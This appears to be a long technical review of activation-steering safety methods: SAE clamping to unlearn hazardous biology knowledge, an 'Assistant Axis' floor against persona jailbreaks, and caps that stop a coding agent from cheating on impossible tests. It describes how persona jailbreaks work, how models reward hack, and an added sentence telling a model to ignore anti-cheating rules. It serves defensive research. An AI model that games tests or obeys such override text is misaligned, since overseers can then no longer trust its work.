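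They first clamped a single feature, active on text about natural selection and adaptation, while the model answered a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. Clamping it to zero changed nothing, and the model still gave the right answer more than 99% of the time. Values down to −5 had little effect. The probability of the right answer began to fall between −10 and −15, and by about −20 the model gave a wrong answer more than 99% probability. Accuracy on unrelated MMLU questions did not fall even at −30.

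Karvonen and colleagues offer a likely reason why clamping features to zero failed. Zeroing removes a concept only if every feature that represents it is chosen, whereas a strong push on a few features can change behaviour even when many others represent the concept too. A negative clamp also makes a larger change. If a feature has a value of 5, clamping it to zero shifts it by 5, and clamping it to −20 shifts it by 25. The negative clamp therefore works more by adding a large opposing push than by deleting information.

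To suppress knowledge more broadly, Farrell and colleagues looked for features that were common in hazardous biology text and rare in Wikipedia articles. Whenever one of these features was active, they set it to a fixed negative value. They compared this method with RMU, a fine-tuning method that disrupts a model's activations on hazardous text while leaving its activations on ordinary text close to their original values.

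When both methods reduced WMDP-Bio accuracy by a similar amount, clamping lowered accuracy on unrelated MMLU questions more than RMU did, but appeared to raise prediction loss on general web text less. Farrell and colleagues concluded that clamping's side effects were similar to or larger than RMU's.

Part of the effect may have come from general disruption of the model. As a control, the researchers clamped a random feature instead whenever one of the original features was active. In the newer Gemma model, this suppressed hazardous knowledge much less and increased the loss on web text. In the older one, it worked as well as clamping the original features, so when to intervene seems to have mattered more there than which feature to clamp.

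### Clamping only when it is needed

Farrell and colleagues' edit changes a feature only when it is active, but a biology feature can also be active in a harmless question. Later work made the conditions stricter. To increase refusal of unsafe prompts, O'Brien and colleagues clamped feature 22373 to 12 only when a separate 7B model classified the prompt as unsafe. The model still refused 85.9% of unsafe Wild Guard prompts, and its refusal rate on safe ones was 9.1%, compared with 68.4% under a constant clamp. With the conditional clamp, accuracy was 66.2% on MMLU and 84.7% on GSM8K.

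Those two scores are closer to the ones from reconstruction alone (66.5% and 85.7%) than to the unedited model's (68.8% and 82.5%). This is odd because O'Brien and colleagues write that safe prompts bypassed the SAE. Some of the remaining loss on MMLU may therefore come from the set-up rather than from clamping harmless questions. The classifier also limits the protection, since any unsafe prompt it misses goes to the unedited model.

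Multiplying the feature's existing value, which needs no classifier, did not separate safe prompts from unsafe ones. At a factor of 250, the refusal rate rose from 21.6% to 55.6% on safe XSTest prompts and fell slightly on unsafe ones, while MMLU accuracy dropped to 43.7%.

For biology, Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, tried two stricter triggers on Gemma 2 2B. They had noticed that feature values were rarely exactly zero, so a clamp triggered by any positive value acts too often. Clamp Prime raises the threshold slightly. Refusal Clamp sets a single refusal-related feature to −500 when any of ten biology features exceeds the threshold.

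They measured retention as the share of above-chance accuracy that survives. With four options, guessing scores 25%, so

retention = (edited accuracy − 25%) / (original accuracy − 25%),

with a maximum of 100%. Clamp Prime lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy from 58.6% to 29.9% and retained 93.1% on selected MMLU subjects. Refusal Clamp reached 27.2% and retained 88.0%. RMU left WMDP-Bio accuracy at 31.5% and retained 100%. In raw terms, MMLU accuracy fell by 1.9 points with Clamp Prime and 3.6 with Refusal Clamp, which shows how much the choice of scale affects the impression.

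Khoriaty and colleagues ranked the methods by multiplying retention on MMLU by the share of hazardous knowledge removed. Refusal Clamp came first with 0.82, ahead of RMU with 0.81. But under this score, removing more hazardous knowledge can offset lost ability, and a method that lost 12% of above-chance accuracy ranked above one that lost none. The removal may also have been fairly crude, since both the RMU and Refusal Clamp models produced gibberish under an attack designed to recover the hazardous answers. A harmless biology question that set off the clamp might also get gibberish.

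### The 99% rule and dynamic guardrails

SAEBench avoids this kind of trade by limiting in advance how much MMLU accuracy the model may lose. For each SAE, its unlearning test tries two thresholds for selecting features, two numbers of features and four clamp strengths, for 16 settings in all. It discards any setting with MMLU accuracy below 99% and reports the lowest WMDP-Bio accuracy among the rest. The test uses only questions that the unedited model answered correctly in every order of the options, so the 99% is relative to that model. In the terms used earlier, the score is the frontier at a capability budget of 1%.

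The rule makes different SAEs comparable, since no SAE can score well by breaking the model. But it is less strict than it sounds, because with about 300 MMLU questions a setting can lose up to three correct answers and still pass, and three losses are consistent with a true loss rate anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%. Choosing the best of 16 settings on the same questions also favours settings that did well by chance. The answers to these questions are probably also the hardest to disturb, because the model gets them right however the options are arranged. Hu and colleagues found with reworded questions that failures tend to occur where the right answer had only a small lead.

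In the last layers that Karvonen and colleagues tried in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, SAEs with between 16,000 and a million features all scored near zero on the unlearning test. Across the benchmark, better reconstruction did not reliably lead to better results on practical tasks, so using a larger SAE won't necessarily reduce the damage that clamping does to ordinary use.

Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, applied the 99% rule to an edit they call Dynamic SAE Guardrails. It decides on a whole input sequence at a time:

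1. Select features that are much more strongly active in hazardous text than in ordinary text.
2. For each sequence, calculate the share of tokens on which at least one selected feature is active.
3. Set a threshold at the 95th percentile of that share in ordinary text.
4. If a new sequence exceeds the threshold, clamp every selected feature to a large negative value at every token. Otherwise, change nothing.

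An occasional biology term no longer triggers the edit, but a passage full of them does. The table shows results for an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B as percentages of the questions that the unedited model always answered correctly.

| Method | WMDP-Bio accuracy | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 100% | 100% |
| Token-by-token clamp | 59.2% | 99.0% |
| RMU | 50.0% | 99.5% |
| Dynamic guardrails | 29.6% | 99.3% |

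The guardrails brought accuracy on hazardous questions close to the 25% expected from guessing. On Khoriaty and colleagues' scale, about 6% of the hazardous knowledge remained, roughly the same as with Refusal Clamp, but with a much smaller measured loss in ordinary performance. Part of that gap may come from differences between the experiments, which used different versions of the model. Khoriaty and colleagues also did not restrict their MMLU test to questions the model always got right.

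The sequence-level test clearly helped preserve MMLU accuracy, which stayed above 99% when Muhamed and colleagues used it. When they strongly clamped their selected features without the test, they removed the hazardous knowledge but also lowered MMLU accuracy.

The MMLU result amounts to two lost answers out of 305, too few to rank the guardrails against RMU on harmless use. With the threshold at the 95th percentile, 5% of the ordinary text used to set it would trigger the clamp. That text came from Wikipedia, and the MMLU subjects were history, geography, computer science and human ageing. A developer can learn little from either about how the clamp would affect a nurse or a biology student, whose harmless questions would be more likely to cross the threshold.

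In a harder test, the text to forget and the text to keep both came from BBC news articles. Muhamed and colleagues reduced the model's score for knowledge of the unwanted articles from 29.5 to 0.4, while its score on the others fell only from 26.8 to 25.7. This is better evidence of precision than the MMLU score, because the two sets had much more in common. The guardrails were less good at stopping the model from repeating unwanted text word for word. The score for such repetition fell only from 21.2 to 11.8.

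### Newer models

In 2026, He et al. extended clamping to newer but still small models. They trained SAEs for Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion weights and used selected features to steer the models towards refusal. They counted any refusal as a success, whether the request was harmful or harmless, so the experiment shows that the features can cause refusals but not that a developer could use them to make a model refuse only harmful requests.

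Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *REINS*, tested Qwen3.5 models with 2 and 4 billion weights on harmful requests hidden inside plausible tasks, such as passing off a backer's questionable cash as small donations to a film's crowdfunding campaign. Earlier sparse autoencoder methods were often too weak to stop the harmful answer, or appeared to stop it only because the text became incoherent.

Their own method first has the model begin an answer without steering, and identifies the features that contribute most to that beginning. The model then generates the answer again with those features set to zero throughout and a fixed set of refusal features strengthened for the first few tokens. Zeroing may work better here than it did for Farrell and colleagues because the method selects features for each prompt and also steers the model towards refusal.

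Ding and colleagues report far fewer harmful responses and largely preserved scores on MMLU-Pro and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. A gate that applies the edit only to high-risk prompts reduced the side effects further. Their dataset pairs each harmful request with a safe one on the same subject, such as how independent film-makers build support for a crowdfunding campaign. Refusals and poor answers on those safe prompts would reveal side effects that a general science test could easily miss.

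## Capping the activation along a direction

Caps and floors should affect ordinary text less than a clamp that acts on every input, and two groups tested them in 2026. Lu and colleagues used a floor to keep chat models in their role as a helpful assistant, and Meek and colleagues used caps to stop a coding agent from cheating on its tests. Both edits greatly reduced bad behaviour with little or no measured loss of performance. The reductions are well supported, but the evidence on performance is weaker because the performance tests were small, and those for the chat models mostly covered tasks on which the floor probably changed little.

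### How the Assistant Axis is built

Lu and colleagues began with 275 roles, from editor to leviathan. Each role had five system prompts, which are standing instructions placed before a conversation. The model answered 240 questions under each prompt, giving 1,200 answers per role. The questions, such as what the model thinks of people who take credit for others' work, invite answers that depend on character. Another language model judged whether each answer was fully in character. Lu and colleagues discarded the answers that were not, then averaged the activations over all tokens of the rest to get one vector per role. The model also answered the questions as itself, with either no system prompt or a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself". At each layer, Lu and colleagues subtracted the mean of the role vectors from the mean activation in these answers to get the Assistant Axis.

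The axis reflects style as well as conduct. In Qwen 3 32B, traits at the Assistant end include transparent, grounded and flexible, while traits at the other end include enigmatic, subversive and dramatic. When Lu and colleagues used soft steering to push Llama and Gemma models far from the Assistant end, the models often wrote in a mystical, theatrical voice. A floor along this direction could therefore suppress dramatic writing as well as harmful behavior.

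### Where the floor lies

Lu and colleagues tested floors at the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the projections in 912,000 answers. They chose the 25th percentile, which is close to the mean for ordinary Assistant answers.

The 25th percentile is easy to misread because it seems to be counted down from the most Assistant-like answers. According to the paper, 330,000 of the answers came from role prompts and 576,000 from prompts that encouraged or discouraged a trait, leaving fewer than 1% from the model answering as itself. An average Assistant answer can hardly be less Assistant-like than three-quarters of such a collection. The appendix also describes the 1st percentile as stricter than the 25th, which is true of a floor only if the count starts at the Assistant end. If it does, the floor lies above about three-quarters of the calibration answers, and a developer who counted from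 the other end would get a much weaker edit.

Lu and colleagues used the same search to choose the layers. They tried blocks of 4, 8 and 16 adjacent layers in Qwen 3 32B, and blocks of 8, 16 and 24 in Llama 3.3 70B, centred at different depths. They settled on layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama.

The floor probably changes a large share of tokens, though each change may be small enough to fit Anthropic's description of the method as a light touch that leaves most behaviour alone. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) reports that Qwen's average activation on ordinary English answers lay above the floor when averaged over the eight layers. But the floor acts on single tokens, which vary around that average. If the average is half a standard deviation above the floor and projections follow a normal distribution,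 the floor changes 31% of tokens at each layer, compared with the half estimated earlier.

Other ways of setting the limit would leave more ordinary text unchanged. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) measures the cosine similarity between activations and a direction for coherent English, both when the model describes a concept and when it acts the concept out. It sets a floor on this similarity midway between the tails of the two distributions. If the distributions barely overlap, nearly all normal text stays above the floor, but smaller departures from normal behaviour also go uncorrected.

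### How much harm the floor prevented

Lu and colleagues tested the floor on 1,100 jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Each prompt contained an instruction to adopt a persona likely to help with something harmful, such as an extremist or a hacker, followed by a harmful question. The prompts covered 44 categories of harm. The researchers used another language model, DeepSeek-V3, to judge the answers, and its judgments matched a human's on 91.6% of a sample of 200.

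The sources disagree about the size of the effect. Lu and colleagues report that harmful responses fell by nearly 60%, while Anthropic's summary of the same work puts the fall at roughly 50%. The absolute rates in *Assistants That Assist Consistently*, a news article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, support the lower figure:

| Model | Harmful answers, unedited | Harmful answers, with floor | Relative reduction |
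|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | 83% | 41% | 51% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65% | 33% | 49% |

The disagreement is too large to be sampling error. A 60% reduction would have left Qwen at 33%, not 41%, and with 1,100 prompts the 95% interval around 41% is about ±3 points. The 60% figure may come from a different run or a different setting in the search.

On either figure, the reduction is large but far from complete. With the floor in place, persona prompts still led to harmful answers at least a third of the time. Without a persona prompt, the three models Lu and colleagues studied gave harmful answers to only 0.5% to 4.5% of the same kind of question.

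### Was there really no capability loss?

Lu and colleagues measured capability on 541 problems from IFEval, 1,400 from MMLU-Pro, 1,000 from GSM8K and 171 from EQ-Bench. They found no overall loss and some slight gains. *Assistants That Assist Consistently* reports that benchmark performance was generally maintained and gives two of the gains: Qwen's score on GSM8K rose from 81% to 83%, and Llama's on EQ-Bench from 83.1% to 84.1%.

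These samples are large enough to rule out serious damage on the tasks they cover. If the floor flips 5% of answers, the 95% interval is about ±1.2 points for MMLU-Pro, ±1.4 for GSM8K and ±1.9 for IFEval. EQ-Bench gives partial credit, so its interval depends on how much each score changes. If the score changes across questions have a standard deviation of 10 points, the interval is ±1.5 points, and Llama's one-point gain is within it.

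Lu and colleagues chose their settings on the same jailbreaks and benchmark questions they used for the reported results. This hardly matters for harm, where the effect is more than ten times the interval, but it matters more for capability. Suppose that 100 settings all had no effect and that their scores varied only by the chance amounts just described. The sum of the four changes would then have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, and the best of 100 independent settings would show a gain of nearly 4 points in the sum, or about 1 point per benchmark. The true bias is smaller because real settings overlap and so are not independent, but some of the slight gains are still probably luck.

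To compare settings, Lu and colleagues converted each benchmark's change into a percentage of its original score and added the four together. A 4% loss in following instructions and a 4% gain in maths would therefore cancel out. The 171 questions of EQ-Bench also carry as much weight as the 1,400 of MMLU-Pro, so noise in EQ-Bench can change which setting looks best. Raj's rule for soft steering avoids both problems by requiring every benchmark to stay within the allowed loss.

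The choice of tasks is a bigger concern. Lu and colleagues found that technical questions, how-to requests and clearly bounded tasks keep a model near the Assistant end of the axis. GSM8K, MMLU-Pro and IFEval consist mostly of such requests, so the floor may act on them less often, or more weakly, than on other harmless uses. EQ-Bench was a sensible addition, but it tests how well a model rates characters' feelings. That is an analytical task, and a model could do it well and still be a poor companion to someone in distress.

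These results also don't show that the floor harms ordinary performance less than soft steering does, because the reported benchmarks compare the model with the floor only to the unedited model. A fair comparison would also include soft steering at a strength that prevents as many harmful answers as the floor does.

### A nearby direction works less well

Lu and colleagues also tried the limit along a slightly different direction, the one along which the role vectors vary most, which they found with principal component analysis. This direction also runs from fantastical characters to Assistant-like ones. Its cosine similarity with the Assistant Axis was above 0.71 at the middle layer and above 0.60 at every layer.

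In both models, limits along this component reduced harmful answers less than limits along the Assistant Axis. The best settings used earlier layers and, in Qwen, a stricter percentile. The component has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the Assistant Axis, so moving an activation along the component shifts it about as far perpendicular to the axis as along the axis, and much of the edit is wasted or has some other effect. In Llama 3.1 70B, a related model, the component did not clearly separate Assistant-like roles from the others, which is why Lu and colleagues recommend the difference of means.

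Capability also fell more, particularly in Qwen, but that comparison is unreliable because Lu and colleagues ran this experiment with a different software library. They switched to vLLM for speed, and it consistently gave scores 2% to 3% lower than the previous library. They attribute at least part of the extra loss to the switch. A difference of 2% to 3% is as large as the losses a capability test is supposed to detect, so the edited and unedited models have to run on the same software.

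### Role-play, fiction and emotional conversation

The floor is likely to interfere most where users want the model to depart from its default character. Lu and colleagues used other language models to play the users in 100 conversations per subject, each up to 15 turns long. Coding help stayed near the Assistant end, while conversations that resembled therapy or were about the nature of AI moved well away from it. Writing help mostly stayed close, but Gemma 2 27B drifted on some writing tasks, probably because the simulated users asked for particular creative voices.

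The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer lay on the axis. Messages that moved the model away from the Assistant included requests to write in a specific voice and confessions of vulnerability, such as a user's description of how badly their hands shook in a pottery class. These messages are innocent, but the floor acts most strongly on them.

Position on the axis is also an imperfect guide to harm. Lu and colleagues gave Qwen a role in one message and asked a harmful question in the next, using 2,750 opening messages and 440 questions for each. The absolute correlation between the projection after the first message and the rate of harmful answers was 0.39 to 0.52, so the projection explained 15% to 27% of the variation. Answers near the Assistant end were very rarely harmful. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from that end, but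 only the demon gave many harmful answers. A floor raises the projections of both roles by about the same amount, so restraining the demon also interferes with the angel role for users who want it.

The case studies suggest that models can still role-play with the floor in place. In one, the prompt told Qwen to be an information broker who helps with insider trading. With the floor, Qwen still took on the role but refused the harmful requests or suggested lawful alternatives. In another, a simulated user became attached to Llama and then said they wanted to leave the world behind. Llama endorsed the idea without the floor, but with it recognised signs of serious distress and encouraged the user to seek out other people.

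These examples are weak evidence of how much capping harms ordinary use, because Lu and colleagues chose conversations that had gone wrong. They also replayed the original user messages, which the simulated users had written in response to the unedited model. A better test would take conversations that had gone well, such as a tense horror story, a rude pirate in a game, or comfort after an ordinary bad day, and ask people whether they preferred the capped or uncapped replies, without telling them which was which. Lu and colleagues suggest pairwise comparisons for qualities that are hard to score.

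Capping may harm stories more than role-play. *Many Are My Names* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to find features that bring out the Assistant character. In the later layers it examined, these features were active during role-play but completely inactive in stories. If the same is true of the Assistant Axis, a floor in later layers would add something that the model normally leaves out of fiction. Some of the features made the model comment on how it would write the narrative instead of writing it. Novelists would find this annoying, and none of the four benchmarks would detect it. However, most features of this kind affected only the Assistant and role-play, not characters in stories, so the risk to fiction is uncertain.

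Meek and colleagues tested the effect on fiction directly, though with soft steering and a different direction. They had a model write short stories in which the main character faces a question where an honest answer would hurt them, such as whether a stereo broke before or after its owner posted it. Steering the model towards reward hacking raised the share of characters who lied from 33% to 56%. Steering equally strongly the other way lowered it only to 27%, which is within the noise for 120 stories. A dishonest character is not a safety failure, so an edit against cheating should ideally leave such stories unchanged. Steering away from reward hacking seems to have had at most a small effect on them.

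### Languages other than English

Yoo and colleagues rebuilt the Assistant Axis for Qwen 3 32B in English and 30 other languages. With only 30 roles and 50 questions, their English version had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one, so the construction replicates well. The floor does not transfer to the other languages, because the average ordinary answer lay above it in English but below it in all 30 others. The gap tended to be wider for languages with less text on the web.

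The floor would therefore push activations at many or most tokens of an ordinary answer in Swahili or Burmese, across eight layers. In these languages it behaves more like soft steering, and the argument that it leaves normal activations unchanged no longer applies. Yoo and colleagues compared activations with the floor but did not measure how well the edited model performs, so the effect on answers is unknown. Lu and colleagues tested capabilities on English benchmarks, so their results don't show the effect in these languages.

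The direction also varies by language. At layer 32, the cosine similarity between the English axis and those of other languages ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. But the English axis worked almost as well against jailbreaks as each language's own axis. With soft steering in nine languages, harmful answers to a persona jailbreak fell from 51% to 23% at the strongest setting. A language's own axis did significantly better than the English one in only one case, by 1.8 points. The exact direction therefore seems to matter less for safety than the position of the floor. Yoo and colleagues suggest calibrating the floor separately for each language, which would probably remove much of the unnecessary editing.

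### Caps, additions and a written rule

Meek and colleagues compared caps with other methods on the same tasks, using Qwen3.5-27B as a coding agent. The main test was ImpossibleBench, a set of programming problems whose tests contradict the problem statement, so the model can pass only by cheating. They measured capability on the original, solvable versions of the same problems. The model attempted each version of the 30 tasks twice, so every rate is based on 60 runs. In earlier runs, the model had cheated on 10 of the tasks but not on the other 20.

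The basic direction is the difference between the average activation when the model reasons about a hack and the average when it decides against one. Meek and colleagues applied it at layer 35 of 64, where it best distinguished the two kinds of reasoning in a small validation set. A cap was reasonable to try because it removes brief spikes in the projection, which predicted an imminent hack better than the projection's average level did.

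They also trained directions by optimisation, which made the model more likely to continue with sentences such as "I should not cheat here" and less likely to continue with 108 hacking sentences from earlier runs. They trained one version to use with a cap and another to add to the activations. Finally, they wrote a set of principles against cheating, and either put these in the prompt or made a direction from the model's activations when it referred to the principles.

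The table shows some of the settings. "Neither" means the model neither cheated nor submitted an honest solution, which includes runs where it submitted nothing.

| Method | Cheated | Honest submission | Neither | Solved original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 27% | 60% | 13% | 75% |
| Cap at −8 | 3% | 72% | 25% | 77% |
| Cap at −16 | 0% | 85% | 15% | 73% |
| Addition of −2 | 3% | 80% | 17% | 72% |
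| Addition of −6 | 0% | 78% | 22% | 77% |
| Optimised direction, cap at −8 | 2% | 75% | 23% | 63% |
| Optimised direction, cap at −12 | 0% | 75% | 25% | 65% |
| Optimised direction, addition of 16 | 0% | 92% | 8% | 82% |
| Optimised direction, addition of 20 | 0% | 95% | 5% | 72% |
| Principles direction, floor at 16.5 | 10% | 58% | 32% | 73% |
| Principles direction, addition of 8 | 3% | 80% | 17% | 72% |
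| Written principles in the prompt | 2% | 78% | 20% | 77% |

The reduction in cheating is almost certainly real, since the 90% interval for the cheating rate is 18% to 37% for the unedited model and 0% to 4% for a method with no cheating in 60 runs. Every method in the full comparison except the floors and the loosest cap reduced cheating to 5% or less. The experiment is too small to rank those methods by safety, because a difference between 0% and 3% is two runs.

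Sixty runs are also too few to show which edit better preserves capability. The cap at −8 and the addition of −2 are well matched, since both left a 3% rate of cheating, but the cap solved only three more of the 60 original tasks. Meek and colleagues would need about 1,200 runs per method to reliably detect a difference of that size with separate samples, and their earlier agent runs took about three hours each. Pooling all settings helps a little. Caps along the basic direction solved 75% of tasks and additions solved 72%, a gap of about 3 points with an uncertainty of at least 7 either way.

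The highest score, 82% for an optimised addition, is weak evidence of an improvement. With that addition, the model solved four more tasks than it did unedited, and the score's 90% interval runs from 72% to 88%. A slightly weaker addition scored 77% and a slightly stronger one 72%, which looks more like noise than a peak at the right strength. With 21 edited or prompted settings, we should expect a few high scores by chance.

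The only capability gap that stands out is with optimised directions, where the three caps solved 66% of tasks overall and the three additions solved 77%. The 11-point difference slightly exceeds its 95% margin of about 9 points, but that margin may be too narrow because it treats repeated runs of the same 30 tasks as independent. The caps and additions also used separately trained directions, so capping itself may not have caused the gap. Still, a cap does not guarantee a small loss of capability if its direction is a bad one.

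The "neither" column suggests another drawback. With the cap at −8, 25% of the runs on impossible tasks (15 runs) ended with neither a hack nor an honest submission, against 13% (8 runs) for the unedited model. The difference could be chance, but Meek and colleagues found that their basic direction overlaps somewhat with a direction for nearing the end of a stretch of reasoning. Pushing away from hacking also makes the model more inclined to finish and submit, which helps when a task is impossible but could be harmful when it is merely hard. The solve rates show no clear sign of this harm, but measuring how often the model gives up early on difficult problems would be a more sensitive test.

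The written principles worked as well as most of the edits, with a 2% cheating rate and 77% of original tasks solved, so a developer who controls the whole prompt might see no need for a cap. Meek and colleagues argue that prompts are fragile. They showed that most of the benefit disappeared when they added one sentence telling the model to ignore any rule that prevented it from passing the tests. This is a real weakness, but they did not give the same instruction to a model with a cap, so the experiment does not show that caps are more robust. They also suggest that a prompt could lose its effect in very long sessions, although it held up in runs of up to 120 turns.

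Meek and colleagues then moved from coding to 309 written requests that invite other kinds of cheating. The unedited model cheated on 42% of them, and 4% of its answers were degenerate. The best methods, using directions retrained for this task, gave these results:

| Optimised direction, retrained | Cheated | Degenerate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Cap at −15 | 23% | 3% |
| Cap at −25 | 18% | 8% |
| Addition of 24 | 12% | 6% |
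| Addition of 28 | 6% | 11% |

The best method here depends on how much degenerate text the developer will accept. If the limit is what the unedited model produces, the cap at −15 is the best of the four. If 6% is acceptable, the addition of 24 beats the stricter cap on both measures. The gap between 3% and 6% is only about nine answers, so the order could change in a larger test. All of the requests invited cheating, so the degenerate answers show how the edits affect responses to such requests, not to ordinary questions.

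## Limits on the size of activations

A cap along a direction can only be as good as the direction. Limits on size avoid that dependence, because a developer can set them without first finding a direction for harm. They can apply to different quantities:

- A norm cap limits the length of the whole vector.
- A coordinate clip limits each entry separately, so that any entry above c becomes c and any entry below −c becomes −c.
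- A length guard limits how much another edit can change the vector's length, usually by rescaling the edited vector to its original length.

In the earlier example, a norm cap at 3.5 turns h = (2, 6, 3) into (1, 3, 1.5). A clip at 5 gives (2, 5, 3), which changes the direction slightly. If soft steering produces (8, 14, 3), a length guard shrinks it to about (3.4, 6.0, 1.3).

A norm cap gives more weight to what the next sublayer adds to the stream, but it doesn't change what that sublayer receives, because the input is normalised. Suppose the cap halves a stream of (2, 6, 3) to (1, 3, 1.5), and the sublayer then adds (1, 0, 0). The uncapped stream would become (3, 6, 3), while the capped one becomes (2, 3, 1.5), which points the same way as (4, 6, 3). Halving the stream's length has doubled the relative weight of the addition. A norm cap therefore makes the model rely less on earlier layers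 and more on later ones.

### Massive activations

Coordinate clips are risky in language models because many models depend on a few enormous entries. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named these entries massive activations in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, where "activation" means a single entry rather than the whole vector. An entry qualifies if its size is above 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA-2 7B, the largest entry was 2,622 and the median was 0.2, and at most four of about 40,000 entries in a short text qualified. They occurred at the first token and at the first full stop or line break, in the same two coordinates of the vector. They appeared suddenly in layer 2 and stayed nearly constant until layer 30.

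These entries barely depend on the text. Across 100 passages, the largest averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. Sun and colleagues concluded that the model uses them as constants. In later layers, attention concentrates on the tokens that hold them.

To test how much the model depends on these entries, Sun and colleagues overwrote them in the layer where they first appear. Setting them to zero in LLaMA-2 7B raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.47 to a value too large for the computer to represent, and cut average accuracy on five question-answering tests from 69% to 37%. In the 13B model, perplexity rose from 4.88 to 5,729. Setting the entries to their average values instead left perplexity on Wikipedia text unchanged in both models and changed accuracy by no more than 0.02 points. This is the clearest support for the earlier preference for centring an edit on the benign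 mean rather than on zero.

Some models depend on these entries much less. Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the test on a wider range of models. These are some of their perplexities on Wikipedia text:

| Model | Unedited | Massive entries set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 4.99 | 26 million |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 7.26 | 18,441 |
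| Gemma 2 2B | 8.05 | 102 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Falcon 2 11B | 4.91 | 5.28 |
| Phi-4 14B | 6.08 | 6.23 |

Setting the entries to their means left all six perplexities unchanged. Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models would collapse, although models in which the entries rise and fall abruptly tended to degrade more. In the Gemma 2 models, massive entries appeared only when the text began with the special marker that normally opens an input, so a developer who left out that marker when choosing a limit would not see them.

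The effect also depends on where in a layer the edit acts. In *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (Raman, Sharma and Zhang, 2025), setting massive entries to zero just after the last matrix multiplication of a feed-forward sublayer raised the perplexity of Qwen2.5 7B from 6.5 to about 72,000. Setting them to zero just before that multiplication raised it only to 6.6. Raman and colleagues conclude that zeroing before the multiplication is safe, but in LLaMA 3.2 3B it raised perplexity on general web text by 37%. The difference between the two edits is puzzling because both are meant to keep massive entries out of the residual stream. Perhaps, when the edit comes before the multiplication, the multiplication partly rebuilds the massive entries from those that remain.

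### What a coordinate clip would do

A clip that looks very loose could still reduce every massive entry. In the LLaMA-2 7B example, a clip at the 99.9th percentile would change only about 40 of the 40,000 entries, but it would cut the largest from 2,622 to less than 46. Clipping the massive entries is milder than setting them to zero, since they would still be among the largest in the vector. But it would make the two massive entries at a token equal in size, when one is normally about 1.7 times the other, and later layers could change the direction of the shortened vector much more easily.

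Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) report experiments that support this concern in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*. In a fine-tuned Qwen3 4B, they set part of the massive token's vector to zero in the input to attention. When they chose the entries with the largest learned normalisation factors, zeroing 10% to 70% of them left MMLU accuracy at 54%, about the same as with none zeroed. Zeroing all of them lowered it to 28%, close to guessing.

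Removing the largest entries did much more harm, cutting accuracy on ARC-Challenge from 87% to 29%. When Shi and colleagues removed the same share of entries at random, accuracy fell to 58%. They say their own mask, which removes 70% of entries by normalisation factor, works because it suppresses the dominant entries. These results suggest the opposite to me. If removing the largest entries ruins the model and applying their mask doesn't, the mask must be sparing most of the entries that matter. The small gains they report in Qwen3 4B also did not carry over to Llama 3.1 8B, where the mask slightly lowered all five test scores unless they trained the model with it.

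A safer clip would give each entry its own range around its usual value, with separate ranges for the first token. Norm caps also need an exception for the first token. Estimating roughly from published sizes, the first token's vector in LLaMA-2 7B is about 3,000 long, and an ordinary token's is 20 to 30. A norm cap of 40 would leave ordinary tokens unchanged and shorten the first token's vector to 40 without changing its direction. But a later addition of length 10 at right angles would then turn that vector by 14 degrees, compared with 0.2 degrees without the cap.

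Models can learn to do without such large entries. Owen and colleagues trained versions of a LLaMA-style model with 1 billion weights. Replacing its normalisation layers and rescaling its weights during training reduced the largest entry from 1,416 to 45 without changing the average accuracy of 50.3%. A limit is dangerous when it is imposed on a model that has already learned to use the large entries.

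### Clipping in an image classifier

Clipping has worked well in image classifiers, a different kind of network from language models. Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, used it to help classifiers detect pictures that belong to none of the categories they were trained on. Such pictures tend to produce a few unusually high activations in the layer before the output, which can make the classifier overconfident. Clipping these activations at an upper limit c lowers that confidence.

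They set c at a percentile of the entries on familiar images. The table shows the results for ResNet-50, a classifier with 1,000 categories. The last column is the share of unfamiliar images that the system wrongly accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones.

| Clip percentile | Accuracy on familiar images | Unfamiliar images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No clip | 75.1% | 58.4% |
| 99th | 75.1% | 44.6% |
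| 95th | 74.8% | 35.4% |
| 90th | 73.8% | 31.4% |
| 80th | 71.9% | 41.5% |
| 65th | 67.1% | 74.6% |
| 10th | 1.2% | 74.7% |

Clipping activations at the 99th percentile achieved about half of the largest reduction in wrongly accepted images, with no measurable loss of accuracy. Clipping at the 95th achieved about 85% of that reduction and lowered accuracy by 0.3 points. Lowering the limit below the 90th percentile made both measures worse. The system can avoid even the small accuracy losses by using the clipped activations to decide whether to accept an image and the original ones to classify it.

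These percentiles don't show how clipping would affect a language model, because *ReAct* clips activations only once, just before the output. A clip in the residual stream would also change the activations in later layers.

### Direction, length and steering

Norm caps and length guards are both based on the assumption that changing an activation's length does little harm as long as its direction is right. The classifier tests by Aparin and Gaintseva give this some support. In 28 combinations of model and dataset, discarding the length never lowered accuracy by more than 0.9 points. Classifiers that used only the length were 45% to 58% accurate, and guessing would give about 50%.

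Length matters more once an edit has turned the activation a long way. Aparin and Gaintseva steered every token to a fixed cosine similarity with the concept direction, then multiplied the length by different factors. The table gives perplexity as a multiple of the unedited model's:

| Cosine similarity after steering | Length × 0.9 | Original length | Length × 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.12 |
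| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| 0.7 | 263 | 152 | 84 |

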